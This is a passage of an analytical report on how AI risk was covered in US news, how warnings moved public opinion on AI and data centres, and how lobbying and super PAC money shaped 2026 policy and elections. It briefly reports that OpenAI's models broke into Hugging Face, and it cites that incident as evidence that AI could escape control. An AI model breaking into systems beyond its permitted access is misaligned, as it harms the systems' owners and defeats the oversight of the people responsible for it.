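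Outlets on the political right gave existential risks slightly more space than outlets on the left, 9.1 per cent of their articles about harm compared with 6.8 per cent. This contrasts somewhat with politics in Washington, where many opponents of regulation are Republicans. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, looked more closely at 7,893 American articles. In coverage of AI safety failures, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones focused on faulty or unreliable systems.

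In the same study, 36.1 per cent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 per cent of those from left-leaning ones mentioned discrimination and toxic content, but the two sides could make opposite complaints. Right-leaning outlets complained of chatbots biased against conservatives and of AI images that showed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a pregnant woman after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacker. All of these stories would be coded as discrimination, but the two groups of readers would probably ask their representatives for very different laws.

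Newspaper coverage of AI also varies by region. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared coverage in North America, China, India and the Middle East from January 2022 to September 2024. They used two language models to write down the moral of each article, such as the need for caution or the value of innovation. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than those from the other regions.

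However, North American newspapers are more negative about most subjects. Piper and Pearman estimate that 33.1 per cent of these newspapers' articles about AI were negative, compared with 40.8 per cent of their articles on other subjects. In the other regions, between 12.8 and 14.7 per cent of articles about AI were negative. When the researchers accounted for each article's general tone, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points.

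That adjustment may go too far, since an article can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other subjects avoids this problem, and it weakens David Sacks's argument that donors must be the cause of Americans' greater pessimism about AI. Americans read gloomier news in general, and newspapers in China are under state control. But the data end in September 2024, before most of the campaigns described above, so they cannot show how cautious American coverage had become by late 2026.

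### Who speaks for science, and who speaks about extinction

Journalists have tended to rely on a few well-known scientists. A 2019 Reuters Institute study measured how often British and American news outlets mentioned the most prominent AI scholars over about 30 years. According to Ryazanov and colleagues' summary, ten scholars accounted for about 70 per cent of the coverage in both countries, and scholars with ties to industry had an advantage. Women made up 6 per cent of the scholars in the sample.

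The journalists are also a small group. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 3,098 articles from four British and American outlets over 11 years, more than 200 of them written by one reporter, Cade Metz. If a few reporters each call the scientists they already know, a handful of people can come to represent a field of many thousands, and they may not be typical of it. An article that quotes Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, for example, gives readers one scientist who is very worried and one who is hardly worried, while the median researcher in the 2023 survey was in between.

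Hinton and LeCun also show why experts and industry can be hard to separate in a count. Both were university professors while Hinton worked for Google and LeCun for Meta. A coder who goes by job titles could classify either man as an expert or as industry, and since a few scientists receive so much of the coverage, such decisions could change the totals noticeably.

No published study appears to have counted whom journalists quote in stories about AI causing human extinction, the subject on which such a count would be most useful. The studies of risk coverage counted only topics, and those that counted speakers looked at AI news as a whole. Horvathova's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics examined British articles that presented AI as an existential risk and tried to identify the main people behind that idea. It was a close reading of selected articles, so it can show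 how journalists build a story about extinction but not how often they quote chief executives in such stories.

The gap is wider still for 2026, because CARMA's figures stop in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face, the employees' letter, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the scientists' appeals of the autumn. Scientists and campaigners may well have been much more prominent in the second half of the year, but nobody has yet published figures that would show it. Counting sources would also miss any influence that works through newsrooms. In December 2025 Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that some of the money for reporting on AI came from the technology's critics. A reporter paid with that money might still quote mostly executives.

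Researchers could test the three accounts by taking every article about extinction from the second half of 2026 and recording who is quoted and what prompted the article. If companies lead the debate, executives should be quoted most and company announcements should prompt many of the articles. If campaigns lead, the articles should follow press releases, organised letters and protests, even when the people quoted are professors. If independent scientists lead, most of the coverage should be prompted by new research and by warnings that scientists issue on their own initiative. The Coxon case would be hard to classify, because a company researcher gave the warning and campaigners soon held a protest in response.

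## Do warnings and campaigns change what the public thinks?

Executives, scientists and campaigners compete for news coverage because they expect it to change people's minds. In experiments, warnings about AI shift opinion slightly immediately afterwards. Warnings about extinction do not seem to make people worry less about bias or lost jobs. There is much less evidence that it matters who gives the warning, or that warnings explain why Americans turned against AI data centres in 2026.

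### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction hypothesis in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants: 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential risk. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups.

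In the first study, participants rated whether AI was likely to cause, or capable of causing, various outcomes. The researchers realised this question might mix up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third study, with 4,800 people, included all three questions. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average answer.

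| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only three of these differences are clearly larger than chance would produce: the two in the top row and the rise of 0.18 below them. The 0.18 rise means that reading about extinction made people more inclined to think AI could do harm now, which is the opposite of distraction. The effects are small. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 readers in every 100 moving up by one point and the rest not changing.

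The fall of 0.42 in the second study is the only result that favours the distraction hypothesis. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for the number of tests, this result had a P value of 0.051, just above the threshold. The result did not recur in the third study, which was larger. Chance is therefore a likely explanation, though the third study was not an exact repeat, because half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American.

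These results come from readers who saw five headlines once. Someone who reads such headlines every week for years might get used to them, or come to see extinction as the main worry. Experiments on readers also can't show whether extinction takes up editors' space or politicians' time, which is often the concern of people who hold the company-interest position. Still, Arvind Narayanan, who had criticised the pause letter in 2023, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong about distraction. He thought that neither individuals nor the groups lobbying for policy had been distracted.

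### Jobs, children and extinction

A warning that doesn't reduce people's other worries can still be a poor way to get them to act. For *From catastrophic to concrete*, Philip Trippenbach and three colleagues tested 18 messages in the United States in October 2025, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst. According to the paper's abstract, extinction came last in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

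This method makes people choose between messages, so it can separate ones they would rate equally highly if asked about each separately. But it measures only relative appeal. If a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to contact their representative and one about extinction would persuade 20, the second could lose every comparison and still be worth sending. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One odd sentence, about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme.

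All four researchers work for campaigning or advocacy bodies. They take extinction seriously themselves, so they might have wished for a different result. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, and participants in the test only had to pick a message. Their focus groups also give reason for caution about the winning theme, jobs. People cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

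The results of an event at Harvard in March 2026 seem to support the opposite conclusion. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone, then discussed the argument with Greg Kestin of the physics department and took questions. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

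The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. With 89 answers in order, the median is the 45th, so if that answer moves into the next range, the median jumps by 20 points. The average rose by only about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Without a control group, nobody can tell how many of the others were responding to the arguments and how many thought they were expected to give a higher number.

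The audience had also chosen to come, and 93 per cent already agreed before Soares spoke that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In a YouGov poll of July 2023, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same statement. But the event does suggest that a long argument may work best on people who know little about the subject. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. An hour of discussion with curious people is very different from a sentence in an online survey, so extinction could work well as a subject for a lecture but badly for a leaflet.

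### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Campaigners list prizewinners first on their open letters because they think it matters who gives a warning. Few researchers have tested this for AI, and no published experiment appears to compare how people respond to the same warning about extinction when it comes from a scientist, a company head, a politician or an activist.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran one of the closest studies, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, which concerns energy use. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text, from a scientist or a journalist, about AI's benefits or harms to the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable text raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by about 21 points, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29. The speaker made a detectable difference to only one of the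 many things they measured, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. But the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so the two speakers differed much less than a chief executive and a protester would.

The same experiment offers weak evidence against the claim that fear sells AI. The unfavourable text lowered people's intention to use AI by about nine points, while the favourable one made them more willing to pay for a chatbot. The evidence is weak because a product that wastes electricity does not sound powerful in the way a dangerous one might.

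In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script told people to worry about catastrophe because the company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the executives with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and participants found the danger much more believable. However, the firm also changed other parts of the script and had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from adding the break-in and how much from dropping the executives.

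In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no statement or a statement by an invented politician about AI, automation and the economy (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). The statement was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. Among people who saw no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points but did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points. Two months later, the researchers no longer found any effect on policy views among the 2,991 people who answered a second survey.

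That experiment provides little evidence about politicians as messengers, because no other kind of speaker made the same statements. A survey covered by E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* is slightly more informative. Half of respondents supported building more data centres when the question named no politician, but fewer did when it presented the building as a push by Donald Trump to develop AI. However, the second version added both AI and Trump, so either could have lowered support.

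In April 2026, a Chinese experiment compared warnings from a wide range of sources. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each looked for 40 seconds at an invented social media post about a risk from AI, attributed to scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI system. Zhang has published the design and the raw data, but the description gives no results.

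A good test would keep the wording of the warning identical and change only the speaker. Researchers could assign people at random to six groups. Five groups would read the same paragraph about extinction, each with a different speaker, who would be a university scientist, the head of an AI company, a politician, an activist or an unnamed writer. The sixth would read nothing. Each type of speaker would need several examples, or the researchers might mistake the effect of Geoffrey Hinton's reputation for that of scientists in general. The politicians would need to come from more than one party. Researchers would then ask people to name the most important problems facing the country before mentioning AI again. Next they would ask about the danger from AI and possible laws, and they would repeat all the questions a month later.

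Such a test would need about 1,000 people in each group, or 6,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 points between two speakers on a five-point scale. That difference is about half the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, and the calculation assumes that answers have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Zhang had roughly 106 people per source, enough to detect only differences of about 0.45 points or more. Researchers could also test the advertising claim directly by asking whether people would buy the company's products or shares. If that claim is right, people should be keener to buy after a warning from the company's head than if the head had said nothing.

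Until somebody does this, the best substitute is to ask people whom they trust. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 10,000 people in five countries, and 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did. In a survey that October by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits. One in five trusted nobody. Both organisations want the public to worry about AI, and the institute has an interest in showing that people trust non-profits. Some of the public's distrust of the technology may also extend to scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* describes research on how Americans see AI science and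 the people who do it, and its title gives the result.

Trust also affects which policies people want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 national American survey that people who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Campaigns for regulation may therefore struggle to recruit people who fear AI but think officials are incompetent. Similarly, Engagious found in 2026 that conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but accepted particular measures, such as an emergency "kill switch".

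### What people think and how much they care

Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others, as distinct from what they think about it. Worry about AI was common long before AI became an important political issue. Most voters in the 2023 YouGov poll wanted governments to prioritize the risk of extinction, and by late 2024 about two-thirds of Battiston and colleagues' control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. But in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

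By autumn 2026 American opinion was clearly negative. In a September NBC News poll of more than 7,000 adults, 70 per cent were more worried than excited about AI, according to KYMA's *NBC News poll reveals Americans' feelings toward AI and data centers* (2026). In another poll a month later, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society and 42 per cent said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). These questions differ too much from those in earlier polls to show how far opinion had moved.

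Change is better measured on data centres, because one pollster asked the same question twice. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that opposition to a data centre within three miles of home rose from 28 per cent in January 2026 to 41 per cent in July. Other polls gave very different figures. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) says the public was evenly divided in September 2025. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten were opposed. A poll published by Napolitan News Service (2026) found more support than opposition in May.

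| Poll | Question about a new data centre | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, September 2025 | Nearby | 44% | About the same |
| Politico and Public First, January 2026 | Within three miles | 37% | 28% |
| Gallup, earlier in 2026 | An AI data centre in the area | Not given | About 70% |
| RMG Research, May 2026 | In the community, after a list of its uses | 49% | 40% |
| Politico and Public First, July 2026 | Within three miles | 24% | 41% |

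The May question first explained that data centres power the internet for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming, which probably made people more favourable. Opposition looks low in both Politico polls partly because 35 per cent of people neither supported nor opposed the idea. Those two polls are the only good evidence of a change in this table, and they show opponents going from nine points behind to 17 ahead in half a year. Anyone could also use the Gallup and RMG polls to claim that the public had changed its mind within months, but they are not good evidence of that.

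Polls from around the November elections differed even more on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from exit polls that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited an October poll in which only 3 per cent called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reported that the Republican polling firm Cygnal later found that AI drove 1 per cent of votes, the lowest share of any option.

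All three figures can be right. A voter who chooses a candidate mainly because of prices but also cares about data centres could tell an exit pollster that data centres were a major factor without naming them as the top issue. Reason adds that voters' main objection to data centres is that they may raise electricity prices, so some of the anger may show up in polls as concern about the cost of living. The exit-poll question also had no precedent for comparison. After the November 2025 elections, Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet established whether data centres were on voters' minds.

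Many people held strong opinions that did not decide their vote. Most Republicans told exit pollsters they opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Cygnal's poll, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries the Democrats should crack down on. When local ballots were only about data centres, opponents nearly always won. Politicians can more safely ignore a demand that voters express in polls but not in general elections, which gives companies and campaign groups more influence over the outcome.

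### Did campaigns cause the change?

The warnings of 2023 seem to have had little lasting effect on the American public. *From catastrophic to concrete* reports that about 60 per cent of people in various polls worried about losing control of AI, with no strong evidence that such fears were growing. Online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the open letters. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news of the suicide of Matthew Raine's son drew attention to it. The family's lawsuit and Raine's testimony to the Senate helped keep the story in the news, so campaigning probably mattered, though it was prompted by a specific death rather than a predicted harm.

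The change in opinion about data centres is also hard to attribute to warnings about extinction, because people complained mainly about electricity, water and the environment. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans' concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) describes scattered local objections that grew into a national movement across party lines. Residents did more of this campaigning than the donors and safety groups whom David Sacks accuses of turning Americans against AI.

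Direct experience can't fully explain public opinion either, because most Americans have never lived near a data centre. In June 2026 few people claimed to know a lot about data centres, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). Battiston and colleagues found that a politician's statement could change what people wanted from the government without changing how much danger they thought their own job was in. Much of what people think about AI must therefore come from other people, including journalists, politicians, neighbours and campaigners.

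Researchers could separate some of these causes by comparing places. Suppose opposition rises from 30 to 55 per cent in counties where a company proposes a data centre, and from 30 to 43 per cent elsewhere. Living near a proposed site then accounts for the extra 12 points in those counties. If a tenth of the population lives there, that adds only 1.2 points to a national rise of 14.2. The other 13 points must come from something that reaches people everywhere, such as news, national campaigns or higher bills. To measure the effect of campaigns, researchers would then need to compare places where campaigns had advertised with similar places where they had not. No study appears to have done this for the change in 2026.

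Between January and July, opposition to a nearby data centre rose by 20 points among Kamala Harris voters and by about eight among Trump voters, which suggests that politics had an influence. Electricity bills don't depend on how people vote, although Democrats and Republicans may live in areas with different prices. Trump's support for the industry gave Democrats another reason to oppose data centres and some Republicans a reason not to.

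Company executives may have done some of the persuading themselves. Mills reports that at a Newsweek webinar after the election, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic communications adviser, complained that executives had warned of mass unemployment without explaining how AI would help ordinary people. Both men were giving their impressions, and neither had measured the effect. But if they are right, the warnings were poor advertising for the companies and caused part of what Sacks blames on donors' "propaganda money".

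Most people in Engagious' August focus groups first learned there of the Hugging Face break-in, the strongest recent evidence that AI could escape control. Opposition to nearby data centres had already risen sharply by then.

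## Who pays, and what did the money achieve?

David Sacks blames donors for turning Americans against AI, while critics of the companies say the industry has bought lenient rules. Lobbyists and super PACs in the United States must report much of their spending, so anyone can check parts of both claims. Companies had far more access to officials than their critics did. But in the 2026 elections, AI company money went to both sides, and there is little sign that it decided many races.

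### Channels of influence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues give a useful list of the ways companies influence policy. In early 2024 they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Lobbying successfully for a good law or simply benefiting from a bad one therefore doesn't count.

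| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and paid lobbyists |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories and professorships |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding facts about training data |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to well-known executives |
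| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money for friendly candidates |

Status most directly affects who speaks for expert knowledge. One interviewee described executives who dismiss outside experts as "old" and say "the builders" are the ones who really understand AI and so are not afraid of it.

Most interviewees worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of those thought the idea made little sense when training a model costs a billion dollars. The majority's concern is closer to Timnit Gebru's complaint that companies want to escape the law than to Sacks's complaint that Anthropic wants too much regulation. But most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American policy. The low score for donations is also badly out of date, because the AI super PACs did not exist at the time.

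Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, reached a harsher conclusion. They examined 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international summits, and found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. That is too broad a test for capture, because Adam Thierer and others make the argument sincerely and it is sometimes right. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the argument contributes to capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public.

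Companies also know more about their systems than officials do, so they might sway the rules by supplying most of the evidence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this on 2,664 public comments about 40 proposed federal rules and requests for information on AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture the rules.

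The word "alone" matters because an executive who can meet a minister has less need to cite sources in a written submission. The researchers also excluded reports attached to submissions, where a company might put its technical material. Supplying evidence also doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

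### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Advocacy is easier to measure. Industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

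Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta spent the most of them that quarter, $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026) in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, compared with $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million between January and March, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

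These sums show how much companies care about Washington, but not what they asked for, because American filings name the subjects a lobbyist raised and not the position the lobbyist took. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Sacks could cite that as proof that Anthropic is buying regulation, and Gebru as proof that it is fending regulation off. Anthropic's public proposals fit Sacks's reading better, but Wei and colleagues warn that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

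The best available figure for Brussels is a count of meetings, not money. Wei and colleagues report that industry took part in 77 per cent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered in 2023, when the EU negotiated most of its AI Act. Interviewees described companies pressing for a broad exemption for open-source models and for a higher computing threshold, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer systems. They also mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister once critical of the technology industry, who helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption that would have covered it. The Act still passed in 2024 with duties for general-purpose models, so companies did not get everything they wanted.

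### Advisers and think tanks

Companies and donors both pay for people who work inside government. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said outside money pays for some official posts that have no public funding. A former congressional staffer thought technical advisers sometimes make an office less likely to support "the most extreme" regulation. That may be because the advisers understand the technology, or because of who pays them.

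Donors worried about catastrophe have used the same channel. Open Philanthropy was the main early funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for fellows to work in Congress and federal agencies. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, whose staff helped draft President Joe Biden's order on AI that October. The capture study's first author was a fellow at RAND.

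These grants support Nirit Weiss-Blatt's claim that a small network of donors has influence over policy. Anyone who expects a Microsoft-funded adviser to favour Microsoft should also expect an adviser funded by Open Philanthropy to take the risk of extinction seriously, and vice versa. The donors stand to gain less money from the rules than a company does, but one-sided advice may lead an official to the same mistake whatever the adviser's motive.

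### The election networks of 2026

Four networks of super PACs spent money on AI policy in the 2026 midterms. Gage and other reports give their donors and aims.

| Network | Main donors | Stated aim | Subject of its adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million from each of the three) | One national rulebook that overrides state laws | Mostly not AI |
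| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Mostly not AI |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, two education unions | Make the industry's money a liability | Candidates' positions on AI |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | Republicans' record on AI |

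Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead. Like Public First, it has one arm for each party, so the two networks' disagreement about AI policy doesn't divide neatly between Democrats and Republicans.

Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit part of a network that also includes super PACs, on condition that none of it was spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the gift as restricted to policy education. The condition may make less difference than it seems. If the non-profit had planned to spend $10 million of other donors' money on education, Anthropic's gift would free that $10 million for something else. The super PACs received money from Anthropic's staff, including $1 million from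 Dario Amodei.

The two largest networks spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but their adverts largely avoided AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). The forum post *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* reports that most of the adverts discussed healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. This makes sense for a group that wants a grateful ally in Congress, because it can use whichever message wins votes and raise AI policy later. As a result, voters could watch the adverts without learning why anybody had paid for them.

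Sacks's theory fits badly with this. Adverts about healthcare could not have made anyone afraid of AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together launched adverts attacking candidates over AI, but only shortly before the election, months after opposition to data centres had risen sharply. Grants to campaign groups and for journalism might still have affected public opinion, but the election money cannot explain the change.

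### Why the published totals differ

Several totals for the 2026 campaign are in circulation, and they measure different things.

- $72.3 million is what AI-focused super PACs had reported as independent expenditures by 6 November. This is spending for or against candidates that a group does not coordinate with any campaign. Gage took the figure from a tracker that collects new federal filings every six hours, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*.
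- $79 million is what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats, by the count of the writer Molly White's tracker. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported it.
- About $110 million probably refers to money raised. AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million by mid-August but had spent only $55.5 million of it on federal races, as Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, reported.
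- More than $180 million is what AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and to groups that do not reveal their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).
- $250 million covers the cryptocurrency industry as well, and appears in White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Crypto accounts for about $170 million of it.

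The first two figures should be close, since both count spending on federal candidates. They differ partly because whoever compiles them must decide which groups are "AI-focused" and which records to use. For one Senate race in South Carolina, Transformer's tracker showed Leading the Future spending $3.2 million, while the press reported $4.8 million. That $1.6 million difference could account for nearly a quarter of the gap between the two totals.

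Money raised is an even less reliable guide to influence. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total is more than White's tracker counted for all AI-focused PACs four months later, probably because the announcement included groups or pledges that the tracker left out.

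None of these totals appears to include Elon Musk's contributions of more than $400 million, which made him the largest donor of the midterms, according to Curi. Musk owns an AI company, so leaving out all his contributions would ignore the richest AI executive in politics. But he also gives for many reasons unrelated to AI, and counting everything as AI money would multiply the industry's apparent spending.

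### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The largest fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. He had also worked for the data company Palantir, and said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million for both networks, which was 42 per cent of everything they spent on primaries.

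Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he came second to Micah Lasher. A group that spent nearly twice as much failed to prevent his defeat. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the network may have replaced one supporter of regulation with another.

The result cannot show whether the adverts worked. If Leading the Future's adverts lost Bores four points and Public First's gained him four, the vote would be the same as if neither set had any effect. The attack may even have helped him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) described how it made him a national symbol of resistance to technology money. Voters in a crowded primary also have many reasons besides the adverts to prefer another candidate.

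Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI. This is the strongest version of the charge against Leading the Future, because the spending can deter legislators even if the adverts persuade no voters. A legislator only has to believe that sponsoring a bill will bring $8 million of hostile advertising. The $15 million on the other side weakens the threat, though legislators could not count on Public First to defend all of them.

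### The general election

After the primary, AI super PACs became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

A group can build an impressive record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Crypto's main network boasted that it had won about 92 per cent of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, for a combined rate of 91 per cent. Spending on safe seats may still earn the winners' gratitude, but those wins don't show whether the money changed the vote.

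Leading the Future did badly in the races that were in doubt. Gage reports that it backed Republicans in three competitive general-election races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina, and that all three lost. The South Carolina candidate, Darline Graham, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage also lists a victory for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, outside the safe seats. If his race counts as competitive, the group won one of four.

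Public First's results were mixed and depended heavily on party. Its Democrats won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while four of its five main Republican candidates lost. The network's donors and its position on AI were the same in all these races, so neither can explain the difference. The Democrat also won in Moskowitz's district, where the safety network had backed the Republican and the light-regulation network had backed the Democrat.

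Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have the best record, having gone "11 for 11" between them against the candidates they targeted. That total counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him, so they targeted ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when the party lost more than 40 House seats to Democrats. If each of the nine had a 90 per cent chance of losing anyway, there would be a 39 per cent chance of all nine losing even if the adverts had no effect. The real chance would be higher, because a national swing hurts all of a party's candidates at once.

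Choosing whom to attack matters as much as choosing whom to support. A new group that wants a reputation for ending political careers will pick opponents who already look vulnerable. Husted looked vulnerable, though he also had wealthy allies. The crypto industry spent $64 million to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, and Brown still won. His win is decent evidence that a very large sum can fail, though it does little to show that a much smaller one succeeded.

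To measure the effect of the adverts, researchers would have to compare targeted candidates with others from the same party who ran in similar districts and had similar polling before the campaign began. Suppose Republicans whom Guardrails Alliance attacked lost six points between September and November, and comparable Republicans lost five. The adverts might then account for one point, which would matter only in a very close race. With ten targets, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

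### Forty-one votes on data centres

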